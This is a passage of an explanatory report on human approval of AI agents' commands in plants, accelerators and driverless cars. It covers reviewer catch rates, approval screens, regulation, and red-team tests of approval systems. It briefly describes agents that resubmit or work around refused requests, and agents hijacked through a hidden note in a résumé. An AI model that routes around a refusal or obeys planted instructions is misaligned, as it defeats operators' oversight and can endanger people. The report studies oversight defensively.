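*Osprey* (Hellert, Montenegro and Sulc, 2025) describes the software that connects language models to the accelerator's controls. The agent writes a complete plan before it calls any tool, and the plan shows which steps depend on the results of earlier ones. An operator can approve, edit or reject individual steps. Osprey saves the state of the work while it waits for the operator's answer, so the agent can then continue from the same point.

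The main demonstration in *Agentic AI at the Advanced Light Source* (Hellert, Montenegro and Sulc, 2025) used insertion devices, which are magnets with an adjustable gap that make the beam give off X-rays. An operator asked the agent to find the range of gaps over the previous three days, move each device through 30 settings in both directions, and measure the beam's height at each setting. After the operator approved the plan, the agent found the right variables among more than 10,000 channels, wrote a measurement script and ran it. The beam's height did not depend on which direction the gap had moved.

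Each device goes through about 60 settings in such a scan. Approving them one at a time would be tedious and would hide the purpose of the sequence. A plan makes the purpose clear, but here the operator approved it before the agent had found the range of gaps, so it could not show how far the magnets would move. A second approval, of the finished script, would let the operator check this. *Human Approval* includes an example with both approvals.

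The measured benefit was faster preparation. Hellert, Bertwistle and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Multistage Physics Experiments at a Large-Scale User Facility*, report that preparation time fell from several hours of manual scripting to a few minutes. They call this a speedup of two orders of magnitude, which would match a fall from five hours to three minutes. The Osprey paper says the manual work took "a couple of hours", which would make the gain smaller. The measurement still took about an hour.

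The accelerator required an operator to approve every write to the control system. The published result covers a single task and doesn't include how many plans operators rejected or corrected. It is good evidence that a control room can work this way, but it doesn't show that the approvals prevented any mistakes.

*Status of Osprey*, by Hellert, Martino and colleagues, reports that the team has since replaced Osprey's own planner with a general-purpose coding agent and that seven US Department of Energy accelerator facilities have deployed the system. A program now screens the agent's code for risky patterns before the operator approves, modifies or rejects the proposed action. Other software then checks the action against a list of permitted channels and their limits. It makes sense to run this check after approval because it can also catch mistakes the operator makes when modifying the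 command. But checking a channel's limits doesn't detect changes elsewhere in the machine during the review.

In *Human Approval*, when the agent asks to write to the controls, the operator sees the channel, the new value, any safety concerns and the purpose of the step. The documentation describes no deadline, so the agent waits until someone responds. That is acceptable for a physics experiment that can start an hour late, but not for the cooling valve. Facilities can also turn approval off, though according to the documentation this setting is only for development. In the 2025 version, users could adjust the approval settings during a session by typing a command. A plant should prevent both the agent and a hurried operator from changing these settings.

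An approval step should not replace independent safety systems, which still have to work when an operator approves the wrong command. *Lightfall* (2026), which describes a similar platform for X-ray instruments, states that its agent and tools are not part of the systems that protect equipment and people.

### How remote staff help a driverless car

On the air vessel, the agent proposes a change and a person decides whether to make it. Driverless cars mostly reverse these roles, with a person giving advice and the car's driving software determining whether to follow it. The industry calls this remote assistance and distinguishes it from remote driving, in which a person steers and brakes from a distance.

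According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), a Waymo robotaxi sends a request to remote staff when it encounters something ambiguous, and its own software keeps driving in the meantime. The staff do not watch the cars continuously. Their tasks range from checking whether a car is clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle, according to Waymo's letter to US Senator Edward Markey. The system sends each request only to someone trained for that type of task.

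In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote staff on duty at any time for about 3,000 cars, or one person for every 43 cars. About half worked in the United States and half in the Philippines. Waymo served six cities then, but by August it was deploying cars to 15, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026). The numbers of staff and cars may therefore have grown since February.

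A message between a car and a Waymo centre takes a median of 150 milliseconds one way for US centres and 250 milliseconds for those abroad. This doesn't include the time a person needs to look at the scene and respond. According to Waymo's letter, the whole exchange takes "a matter of seconds" on average. The letter gives no worst-case figure, although the senator had asked for one. In the vast majority of cases, the car resolves the question itself before the answer arrives. Waymo does not use these requests to avoid collisions, because there would be no time to wait for an answer.

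If a Waymo car loses contact with the staff, it can keep driving until it finds a suitable place to pull over. Aurora (2026), which operates driverless trucks, says that not getting an answer should not affect a truck's safety, whatever the reason. The truck would make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. Zoox, another robotaxi company, told the senator that its cars can also pull over without a connection, and it makes fewer cars available when its remote staff are too busy.

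Companies differ in how much control they give their staff. At May Mobility, staff can approve a manoeuvre that the vehicle proposes outside its pre-approved behaviour, much like the escalation on our air vessel. Tesla's staff can drive a car directly as a last resort, but they can take over only when it is moving at 2 mph or less, and they can't drive it faster than 10 mph (16 km/h). Waymo has a tool that moves a stopped car from a fast road onto the shoulder at 2 mph. As of February, Waymo had never used it outside training.

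The car's ability to reject advice does the same job as rechecking the machine state after an approval. In one of Waymo's examples, a car delayed taking a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it. It is unclear how reliable this protection is. Senator Markey's office says that all the companies claimed their cars would ignore dangerous advice, but that an NTSB investigation of an incident with a Waymo car casts doubt on this. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that none of the seven companies disclosed how often their staff intervene. Without that number, outsiders can't calculate an error rate.

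### When many requests arrive at once

In December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a person a request to confirm that it is safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the Saturday of the power cut. The requests formed a backlog, and in some cases the late answers added to the congestion.

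The average response time on ordinary days is a poor guide to the delay in an emergency, when many requests can arrive together. If 70 people each need 15 seconds per answer, they can answer 280 requests a minute. If 1,000 cars send requests at once, the last one waits about three and a half minutes.

Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. According to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, some robotaxis were blocking others. Staff who handle each car separately may be unable to clear such a jam, because one car can't move until another does.

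A stopped car is usually safe for its passengers, but many stopped cars can block a fire engine. Waymo eventually paused its service in the area and directed its cars to pull over and park. It has since started giving the cars information about power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. Relying less on human confirmation in these unusual conditions seems reasonable, because the cars already had a rule for dark signals and a confirmation that arrives after the junction has jammed is of little use.

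The same thing could happen in a plant. If a shared cooling-water pump failed and ten reactors needed their second valve opened within 6 minutes, a single operator would have 36 seconds for each request.

### Testing the approval system

A plant can find many of these weaknesses before an emergency. The *Agentic AI Red Teaming Guide* (Huang et al., 2025), from the non-profit Cloud Security Alliance, describes how to test agents by simulating attacks and failures. One of its 12 categories is "Checker-Out-of-the-Loop", where the checker is the person or program that is supposed to be able to intervene.

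The table applies four of the tests to our reactor. A plant would run them on a simulator or with the reactor empty.

| Test in the guide | On the reactor | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Suppress or delay an alert | Keep the request off the operator's screen | The request reaches the operator another way, such as by phone |
| Delay the human response | Leave the request unanswered | A second operator receives it after 3 minutes, and the valve opens after 6 |
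| Simulate a critical failure with no human available | Disconnect the control room | The valve still opens |
| Look for fallbacks that need unavailable resources | Cut the network as well | The valve opens without it |

Huang also recommends logging what happens when a response exceeds the time limit, and measuring how long the system takes to switch to its fallback. Under the guide, testers set the time limit themselves, so a company could pass with one that is far too long for its process. A plant should calculate the limit from the process safety time before testing.

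Tests should also cover very late answers. If an operator approves the 7.5 bar request an hour after it expires, the software should refuse to run the command and ask for a new request with current readings.

The guide gives procedures but no results, so it can't show how often real approval systems fail. One of its stress tests checks whether the system still detects anomalies when they come in quick succession. A plant should also test what happens when operators receive more requests than they can answer, because that is how Waymo's system failed in San Francisco.

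## How often do human reviewers catch dangerous commands?

No published study appears to have measured how often people catch an agent's dangerous commands to a real plant or vehicle. The nearest work, *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024), compared two groups of people running a simulated formaldehyde plant, one with an AI system's suggestions and one without. The participants carried out the suggestions themselves rather than judging commands that a machine was about to send. Research on human oversight in general relies mostly on artificial checking tasks or on theory, according to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026).

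The evidence is indirect and comes from control-room alarms, one confirmed mistake by a remote assistant for a driverless car, and experiments with office and coding agents. In those experiments, people caught from under 10 to about 76 per cent of the problems.

### Alarms in the control room

An explosion and fires struck the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales on 24 July 1994. HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* lists several causes that would also make it hard for a human reviewer to judge an agent's request. The control system showed a valve as open when it was shut. The screens gave no proper overview of the process, and the large number of alarms made operators respond less effectively. Staff also tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down.

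An agent could ask to increase the flow into a vessel because the outlet valve appears to be open. The operator's screen would also show the valve as open, and the one alarm that contradicts this might be far down a long list.

Companies now have limits on how many alarms an operator should receive. The IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) collects these limits from the American standard ISA-18.2, the international standard IEC 62682 and the industry guide EEMUA 191.

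| Measure | Target | Poor |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms per operator console in ten minutes | About 1 | More than 2 |
| Most alarms in any ten minutes | 10 or fewer | More than 20 |
| Share of time in an alarm flood | Under 1% | Over 2.5% |

An alarm flood begins when more than ten alarms arrive in ten minutes, and ends when fewer than five arrive in ten minutes. The target of one alarm per ten minutes assumes an operator needs about that long to assess a problem, correct it and see the reading recover.

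If an agent sends 200 approval requests a day, one arrives about every seven minutes on average. The requests alone exceed the target rate for alarms. The comparison is rough because approving a routine change usually takes less work than dealing with an alarm. But the requests would not arrive evenly, because an agent that responds to a disturbance will probably ask for the most changes just as alarms increase. IEC's *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (2022) covers alarms, so a plant could meet every alarm target while an agent's requests took up the rest of the operator's time.

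The limits rest largely on the practical experience of the companies that helped write the standards, according to an article distributed by the control-system supplier Emerson. According to the trade magazine Chemical Engineering, an operator can manage at most 12 alarms an hour over the long term, but research on operators' performance still needs to validate the targets. The limits don't measure human error, so nobody can use them to calculate how many more mistakes an operator makes at 12 requests an hour than at six.

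### A wrong answer about a school bus

On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children on the other side of the road. The bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out.

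This account comes from the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). There was no crash, and the NTSB has not yet determined the cause. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

The car's first decision was right, but it then followed a human assistant's wrong advice, which Waymo's cars can reject. This one mistake doesn't show how often the assistants are wrong, but it suggests that a "No" should need stronger evidence than a "Yes", such as agreement from the car's own software. The wrong "No" sent the car past children boarding a bus, while a wrong "Yes" would only have made it wait briefly.

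### When people trust the machine's answer

Automation bias is undue trust in a machine's advice. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested for it on 122 questions that an AI model answered with low confidence. The model got 46 right and 76 wrong. When people saw the model's top two answers, they were much more accurate on the questions it got right but not meaningfully more accurate on those it got wrong, where they adopted wrong AI answers more often than not. This imbalance didn't appear when people worked on parts of a question without seeing the model's answers.

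A control room could use that arrangement by having the operator enter the highest pressure that is currently safe before seeing the agent's request for 7.5 bar. Nobody has tested this on a plant, and it would be too slow for routine requests.

People also miss errors when the work looks finished. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete programming tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks didn't reveal. The instructions had warned participants that those checks covered only basic functions, but they fixed only 28 of these 71 defects (39 per cent). In 79 per cent of the misses, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5. An operator's confidence is therefore poor evidence that a review was thorough. Time spent on the task was a better sign, since participants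 averaged 10.8 minutes when they caught the defect and 5.8 when they missed it.

A hijacked agent is even harder to catch. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 303 people everyday and professional tasks with agents that had been compromised, for example by a hidden note in a job applicant's résumé. Only 8.6 per cent noticed that something was wrong, although 75.3 per cent had felt confident about recognising AI risks. They were trying to finish their tasks and had not been told to look for attacks, so a trained reviewer should do better. But in some scenarios, experts were more easily deceived than other participants, because they trusted the agent's process and paid less attention to its content.

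### What approval rates show

Most of the data on approvals comes from coding agents because they can ask for permission dozens of times a day. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says these frequent requests lead to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, approve 97 per cent of permission requests, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

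A high approval rate alone doesn't prove that reviewers are careless. If 1 request in 10,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.99 per cent of requests and one who never reads them approves 100 per cent, so their approval rates are too close to distinguish them reliably.

A reviewer that approves nearly every request can still be fairly good at catching dangerous ones, if most requests are harmless. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a sample deployment in which OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, took 10,000 actions, of which 720 needed approval. An automated reviewer approved 713 of those, or 99 per cent. In a separate test, it refused 90.3 per cent of invented cases in which an agent went dangerously beyond its task.

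Claude Code's users reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents, which Anthropic takes as a sign that they examine plans more closely than single commands. That may be true, but people also reject plans because they prefer a different approach.

Anthropic had a research company test how often people catch dangerous commands, using 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command that could not actually run. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automatic classifier, a model that checks each command, blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

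Anthropic published these numbers to explain why it was making the classifier the default, and the testers were working on someone else's project. A plant operator, who may be standing 100 metres from the vessel, has more reason to read carefully. But the planted command was obviously dangerous. A request to set 7.5 bar while someone has closed the isolation valve in front of the relief valve looks normal unless the operator checks that isolation valve. The classifier's 89 per cent may not hold for a plant either, because it judged software commands. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

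Some users stop reviewing commands altogether. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission requests switched off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems involving agents and users' files, and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. Automatic approval was a factor in 80 of those cases, and requests that didn't show what the command would do were a factor in 31. Some cases involved both.

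### Seven dangerous requests a year

Suppose a plant's agent sends 200 requests a day to human reviewers, and 1 in 10,000 is dangerous.

200 × 365 ÷ 10,000 = 7.3 dangerous requests a year

The 1 in 10,000 is an assumption, since nobody has measured the rate for a plant.

The catch rate is just as uncertain. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the few experiments that asked people directly to approve or refuse an agent's actions. It gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, and half of the requests broke a rule that the user had set. In one case, the user allowed the agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copied the raw invoice rows into a file and then asked to send that file to the auditor, who was an approved recipient.

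| Experiment | Problem to catch | How common it was | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A clearly dangerous command | Once in a session | 13.6% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | A hidden defect in code | 2 of 6 tasks | 39% |
| Hossain and colleagues, ordinary request | A broken rule | 6 of 12 requests | 45% |
| Hossain and colleagues, best screen | A broken rule | 6 of 12 requests | 76% |

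People caught more when problems were more common. The experiments' tasks differ too much to show that frequency was the reason, but Hossain and colleagues expect habit to become the main risk when violations are rare. If 1 in 10,000 requests were dangerous, that would be a far lower rate than in any of these experiments.

| Share the reviewer catches | Dangerous requests missed per year | Chance of at least one miss in a year |
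|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.7 | 52% |
| 76% | 1.8 | 83% |
| 50% | 3.7 | 97% |
| 13.6% | 6.3 | Over 99% |

A dangerous command that a reviewer misses may not cause an accident, because the air vessel still has its other protections. With those working, one dangerous pressure command a year meant one rupture in 100,000 years. If all the missed commands concerned that vessel, it would rupture about once in 137,000 years with a reviewer who catches 90 per cent of them, and about once in 27,000 years with one who catches half. Only the rate for the 90 per cent reviewer is broadly acceptable on the British scale for a single death.

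With the best screen, the volunteers also refused 14 per cent of harmless requests. At that rate, the plant's reviewers would wrongly refuse about 28 requests a day, or roughly 1,900 for every dangerous one they caught. Operators would probably refuse less often when nearly every request was harmless, but they would then be likely to miss more dangerous ones.

### When a refused request comes back

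The calculation assumes that the agent sends each dangerous request once. If a reviewer catches a share c of dangerous requests and the agent keeps resubmitting one until it has sent it n times, then:

chance that it gets through = 1 − cⁿ

| Times submitted | Gets through a 90% reviewer | Missed per year | Gets through a 50% reviewer | Missed per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.7 | 50% | 3.7 |
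| 2 | 19% | 1.4 | 75% | 5.5 |
| 3 | 27% | 2.0 | 88% | 6.4 |
| 5 | 41% | 3.0 | 97% | 7.1 |

After five submissions of the same request, the careful reviewer misses nearly as many requests as the careless one missed on the first submission. The formula treats each review as independent. An operator who remembers refusing the same request an hour ago should do better than the formula predicts, but one who has lost patience or just started the next shift may do worse.

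An agent may try again after a refusal. Trębacz and colleagues note that an agent trained to finish its task is under pressure to treat an approval step as another obstacle. A software practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) refused several requests, but the agent continued with another approach, and the practitioner couldn't tell whether it still respected the intended limit. This persistence is often useful in a coding agent, and Codex finds an acceptable alternative more than half the time when a request is refused. But an agent that is refused 7.5 bar for the air vessel might try 7.4 bar instead.

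A refusal therefore has to persist and cover the command's physical effect as well as its exact text. If the operator refuses to raise a vessel's pressure target to 7.5 bar, the software could block any increase in that target, from any agent, until an authorized person lifts the block. The next shift should see the refusal and the reason for it. Requests that make the plant safer need an exception. If an operator refused to open the reactor's cooling valve at 80 °C, that refusal should not stop the valve from opening at 95 °C.

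OpenAI stops a Codex run after repeated refusals, whereas Claude Code returns to manual approval after its classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. Stopping the run would suit a plant better, provided the equipment can safely continue without the agent. Manual approval would send requests from the agents that look most suspicious to a person who may already be overloaded.

### Fewer requests and better screens

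The simplest remedy is to send people fewer requests. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes limiting each reviewer's load, and pausing low-priority agents or adding reviewers when the queue exceeds that limit. In OpenAI's sample, automated review cut the requests that reached a person from 720 to 3. Anthropic found that testers caught fewer dangerous commands late in a session, which suggests that a lighter load would help, but the company didn't test this by giving some testers fewer requests.

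Filtering can also let dangerous commands through without review. Suppose software handles 90 per cent of our plant's requests without a person but wrongly runs 1 in 10 of all dangerous commands, or 0.7 a year. The other 6.6 still go to the reviewer. To keep total misses at 3.7 a year, the reviewer would have to catch at least 56 per cent of them, up from 50. The filter is worth having only if the lighter load raises the reviewer's catch rate above 56 per cent.

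Better evidence on the screen has the strongest experimental support. Hossain and colleagues compared four screens, with 20 volunteers using each.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, the user's rule and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
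| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from adding facts. Organising them reduced unsafe approvals by a further 8.3 percentage points, but the adjusted estimate ranged from a reduction of about 20 points to an increase of about 4, so the benefit of organising them is uncertain. When a violation depended on a chain of earlier steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 requests on the screen that organised the facts, the same as on the log. For the air vessel, such a chain could be a series of small pressure increases, which a cumulative limit would catch more reliably than a person.

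A better screen can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested a new display of an agent's work on 12 people. The time they needed to find errors fell by 0.65 standard deviations (a common unit of how much results vary), a moderate improvement, while accuracy rose by only 0.18, too little to be meaningful. When people missed an error, their confidence in the agent's answer was 0.85 standard deviations higher than with the old display. These figures are imprecise because the study was so small, but they are a good reason to test a new approval screen by the share of dangerous commands operators catch, not by how much they like it.

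Reviewing 200 requests a day at 33 seconds each would take almost two hours, compared with less than one hour using the short description. A plant that adds evidence to the screen therefore also has to give operators time to read it.

### A second reviewer

Two independent reviewers would together miss 1 per cent of dangerous requests, or 0.07 a year, if each caught 90 per cent, and 1.8 a year if each caught half. No published trial appears to have tested a second human reviewer on agents' commands. It is doubtful that the two would be independent, because they may rely on the same screen and each may check less carefully when someone else is also checking.

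Anthropic's experiment indirectly indicates how much reviewers' mistakes overlap. The classifier missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. The testers caught 6 of those, but would have caught about 16 if their mistakes had been independent of the classifier's. Combining the two would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent. A person and a model presumably differ more than two operators with the same training, so two operators' mistakes might overlap even more.

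A second reviewer would be more useful if they had a different source of information. For example, one operator could read the screen while a colleague in the plant looks at the isolation valve itself.

### Planted requests and training

A plant with seven dangerous requests a year has too few real cases to measure its reviewers' catch rate, and it may never notice the ones they missed. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* suggests adding known bad requests to the queue and counting how many of them the reviewers catch. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes measuring how reliably people catch problems in the work of agents that do AI research, after allowing for gaps and failures in automated monitoring.

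One planted request a day would add 0.5 per cent to the workload and, after a year, would give the facility's average catch rate to within about 5 percentage points. The software must make it impossible for a planted command to run, as in Anthropic's test, and should stop planting them during a disturbance, when the operator's full attention is needed.

Planted requests might also keep reviewers alert, because they would see a bad request every day instead of about once every seven weeks. The evidence for this is weak. In the coding experiment, participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had failed visibly, but only 1 of 11 when they had completed one correct task between the visible failure and the hidden defect. If alertness fades that quickly, one planted request among 200 would help for only a few minutes, though it would still be useful for measuring how often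 reviewers catch bad requests.

Some evidence suggests that training helps, especially when people see their own mistakes. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, participants caught 27.8 per cent of hidden defects in the first round and 51.4 per cent in the second, after seeing how their solutions had performed. The experiment had no comparison group that continued without feedback, so some of the gain may have come from practice. Li and colleagues let people experience attacks by a compromised agent, and more than 90 per cent of those who recognised the risk said they had become more cautious. The study did not show that these people caught more attacks afterwards. Feeling cautious may not be enough, since the participants who missed hidden defects in the first experiment had felt sure of their work.

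The most useful training for control room operators would probably be on a simulator that shows the physical result of each command they approve. For example, an operator who approves a pressure of 7.5 bar while the isolation valve is closed would see the pressure rise in a vessel whose relief valve can't release it.

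## What do laws, standards and official guidance require?

No US or EU law appears to require a person to approve each hazardous command that an AI agent sends to a plant or a vehicle. The official document closest to such a requirement is voluntary guidance. Binding rules mostly constrain an agent indirectly, through duties on equipment makers and on companies that change a hazardous process.

### The December 2025 guidance

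CISA and its partner agencies in North America, Europe, Australia and New Zealand wrote guidance for companies that run critical infrastructure. They advise that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for operational technology (OT), because AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently and because a model can invent information that misleads an operator.

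They do not define "safety decision". The phrase could cover only trips and interlocks, in which case an agent could still change the target pressure of our air vessel. It could also cover deciding that a command is safe enough to run without review, which would rule out using a language model as the only risk scorer. The wider reading makes more sense, because a dangerous command that gets a low score would run without review.

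Under Principle 4, on oversight and failsafes, humans are responsible for functional safety. Where AI only gives advice, the agencies suggest putting its recommendations through the plant's existing process for approving changes. They urge caution with AI that directly influences control, because a problem can escalate before operators notice it. If AI updates control logic, they recommend adding points where a person must step in, triggered, for example, by a safety threshold or an alternative sensor.

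They also want logs to record the AI under its own identity, separate from those of ordinary users and machines, so an agent could not work through an engineer's logged-in session. Operators should define when the plant falls back to conventional automation or manual control. Their safety and emergency procedures should cover how the AI could fail and how to bypass or replace it.

The guidance sets no target for how many bad commands human reviewers should catch. A plant could therefore follow it closely while its reviewers miss most bad commands, as people did in several of the experiments with software agents.

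The document's disclaimer says that it imposes no requirements and that all actions taken under it are voluntary. A company can, however, make parts of it binding on a supplier through a contract, and CISA recommends doing so for details of any AI built into a product.

### Which systems the EU AI Act covers

The main safety duties in the European Union's AI Act apply only to "high-risk" systems. AI that controls equipment can count as high-risk if it is a safety component of critical infrastructure or part of a product that needs an independent safety assessment under EU law.

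In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the definition of a safety component. The definition now covers components meant to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, and components whose failure would endanger them. AI used only to improve performance or efficiency does not count, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

That exception matters for agents, such as one that adjusts the pressure in a city's gas network. Its purpose may be to save energy, but a wrong pressure could set houses on fire, as happened in the Merrimack Valley. The law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte calls this the "consequence-based route" in *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*.

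The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), published in May, put more weight on whether the system itself protects the infrastructure. They give these examples:

| AI system | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Pressure sensor in a drinking-water network | Yes |
| System that monitors traffic and adjusts the traffic lights | Yes |
| Maintenance forecasts for a gas pipeline with independent safety systems | No |
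| Warnings of likely power cuts, which a grid operator then acts on | No |

The guidelines also exclude systems that only optimise performance. A gas company that read them without also reading the July amendment might wrongly conclude that its pressure agent was exempt. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard points out that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the act authoritatively.

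Most industrial plants fall outside the infrastructure category, which covers digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Under the draft guidelines, the category applies only to operators that a national government has formally identified as critical, and it excludes oil, hydrogen and the nuclear parts of power stations. A chemical plant like the one in Louisville would not be covered. The Commission has noted proposals to widen the category but considers it too early to do so.

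According to Addleshaw Goddard, the draft guidelines treat human involvement as a duty for high-risk systems, but adding a human approver does not change whether a system is classified as high-risk.

### What human oversight means in the AI Act

*Article 14*, as published on the European Commission's page, requires the maker of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override or reverse that output, stop the system in a safe state, and stay aware of automation bias.

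The article does not require approval before a command runs, even a command to raise the pressure in a gas network. Its strictest check applies to remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd, where at least two people normally have to confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

The power to stop the system also needs careful design in a plant. If an operator halts our air vessel's agent after it has set the target to 12 bar, the PLC will keep driving the pressure towards 12 bar. A stop button serves the article's purpose only if it also resets the target to a safe pressure.

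Companies that use high-risk AI systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary support and "competence, training and authority", according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*. They must also keep logs for at least six months and report risks and incidents, according to the summary on the European Commission's *Article 26* page.

The EU has postponed these duties because the supporting technical standards were delayed. They will apply to critical infrastructure from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026, and to AI in products from 2 August 2028. A type of system already on the market by the relevant date is exempt, including new units sold later, until its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

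It is unclear whether replacing an agent's language model would count as a significant design change. It probably should, because agents built on two models from the same company can differ greatly in how readily they ask a person for help.

### Machinery from January 2027

The EU's new Machinery Regulation replaces its older machinery directive on 20 January 2027. It requires manufacturers to design machines so that connecting another device, including a remote one, does not lead to a hazardous situation. The machines' control systems must also withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious interference. An agent that sends commands to a coating machine is such a connection, so a manufacturer that offers this feature should have to show that a wrong command cannot injure anyone.

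Machine-learning safety components with fully or partially "self-evolving behaviour" must undergo independent assessment, according to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*. Most agents would probably fall outside this requirement, because a language model does not normally change its own weights while it works, and an agent that adjusts spraying speed is not performing a safety function.

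AI safety components in machines were due to come under both the AI Act and the machinery rules. In July 2026, an amendment moved nearly all of these duties into the Machinery Regulation, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026). EUROGIP, a French body concerned with occupational risks, notes that the result will depend on what the Commission writes. The new AI requirements have to apply by 2 August 2028, about 18 months after the regulation itself takes effect. Until then, machines with AI must meet the general safety requirements.

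### What process-safety and security standards already demand

IEC 61511 is the international standard for safety instrumented systems (SIS) in process plants. It requires sufficient independence between the SIS and the ordinary control system, a security risk assessment of the SIS, and a formal procedure for changing it.

Under that procedure, an agent could not raise the air vessel's trip point from 9 bar to 11 as a routine adjustment. Engineers would first have to analyse the effect on safety, and someone with authority would have to approve the change. Moving the target pressure from 6 bar to 7 is ordinary operation if the plant has already approved that range.

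Installing the agent is itself a change that the plant should assess. For example, if the agent raises the frequency of dangerous pressure commands from once in ten years to once a year, the expected frequency of rupture rises from once in a million years to once in 100,000, with the same alarm, trip and relief valve. The plant's safety calculation would no longer be valid, even though nobody had changed the safety instrumented system (SIS).

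Britain's HSE treats the standard as good practice, though it is not a law. In the United States, the federal process safety management rule is binding on sites that hold more than set quantities of certain hazardous chemicals. Before such a site changes its technology, equipment or procedures, it must consider the effect on safety and set out who has to authorise the change. A chemical reactor might bring a site under the rule, but a vessel of compressed air alone would not.

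IEC 62443 covers the security of industrial control systems. It divides a plant into zones with controlled connections between them, and it requires software as well as people to identify themselves and work within assigned permissions. It also calls for the control system to check the content of inputs that affect the process, which is the job of a validator. Its highest security level includes approval by two people for actions with serious consequences, such as changing a critical setpoint. It advises against such approval when safety requires an immediate response, such as an emergency shutdown.

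This is very close to what an agent needs, although it was written with human operators and attackers in mind. But few plants build to the highest level, and security checks alone do not catch a valid command that is wrong for the current machine state.

Standards for AI in safety functions are less mature. A 2024 technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469, describes methods for using AI in safety-related systems but sets no requirements. Its committee began work on a technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, that would set them. CISA lists the lack of AI standards for operational technology as an obstacle and warns that AI systems may not meet the strict safety standards for critical infrastructure.

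### Vehicles

The AI Act leaves cars largely to separate vehicle law, and only a few of its articles apply to them directly. It mainly affects cars by requiring the European Commission to take the act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules. AI that adjusts traffic lights may therefore fall under the full act, while AI that operates a car's brakes does not.

The UN vehicle regulations are more specific. Regulation No. 155 covers cybersecurity, and Regulation No. 156 covers software updates. If installing an update while driving would be unsafe, the manufacturer must ensure that nobody can drive the vehicle during installation. An AI agent with permission to send updates to a fleet would have to work within these rules.

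Regulation No. 157 covers cars that keep their lane automatically and may prompt the driver to take over. If the driver does not respond, the car must begin a risk-minimising manoeuvre, normally no sooner than 10 seconds after the prompt. The regulation is a binding version of the rule that equipment should move to a safe state when nobody responds.

The United States had no federal standard for the training, workload or response times of remote assistants when Senator Markey called for federal oversight in early 2026.

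California has gone further, mainly to help emergency services. Since July 2026, a 2024 law, AB 1777, has required companies with driverless cars to provide a phone line for emergency responders. If officials declare an area off limits, a company must direct its cars to leave or avoid it within two minutes. This rule could have helped during San Francisco's power cut, but the law sets no time limit for answering a car's request for help.

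### California's failed bill on human approval

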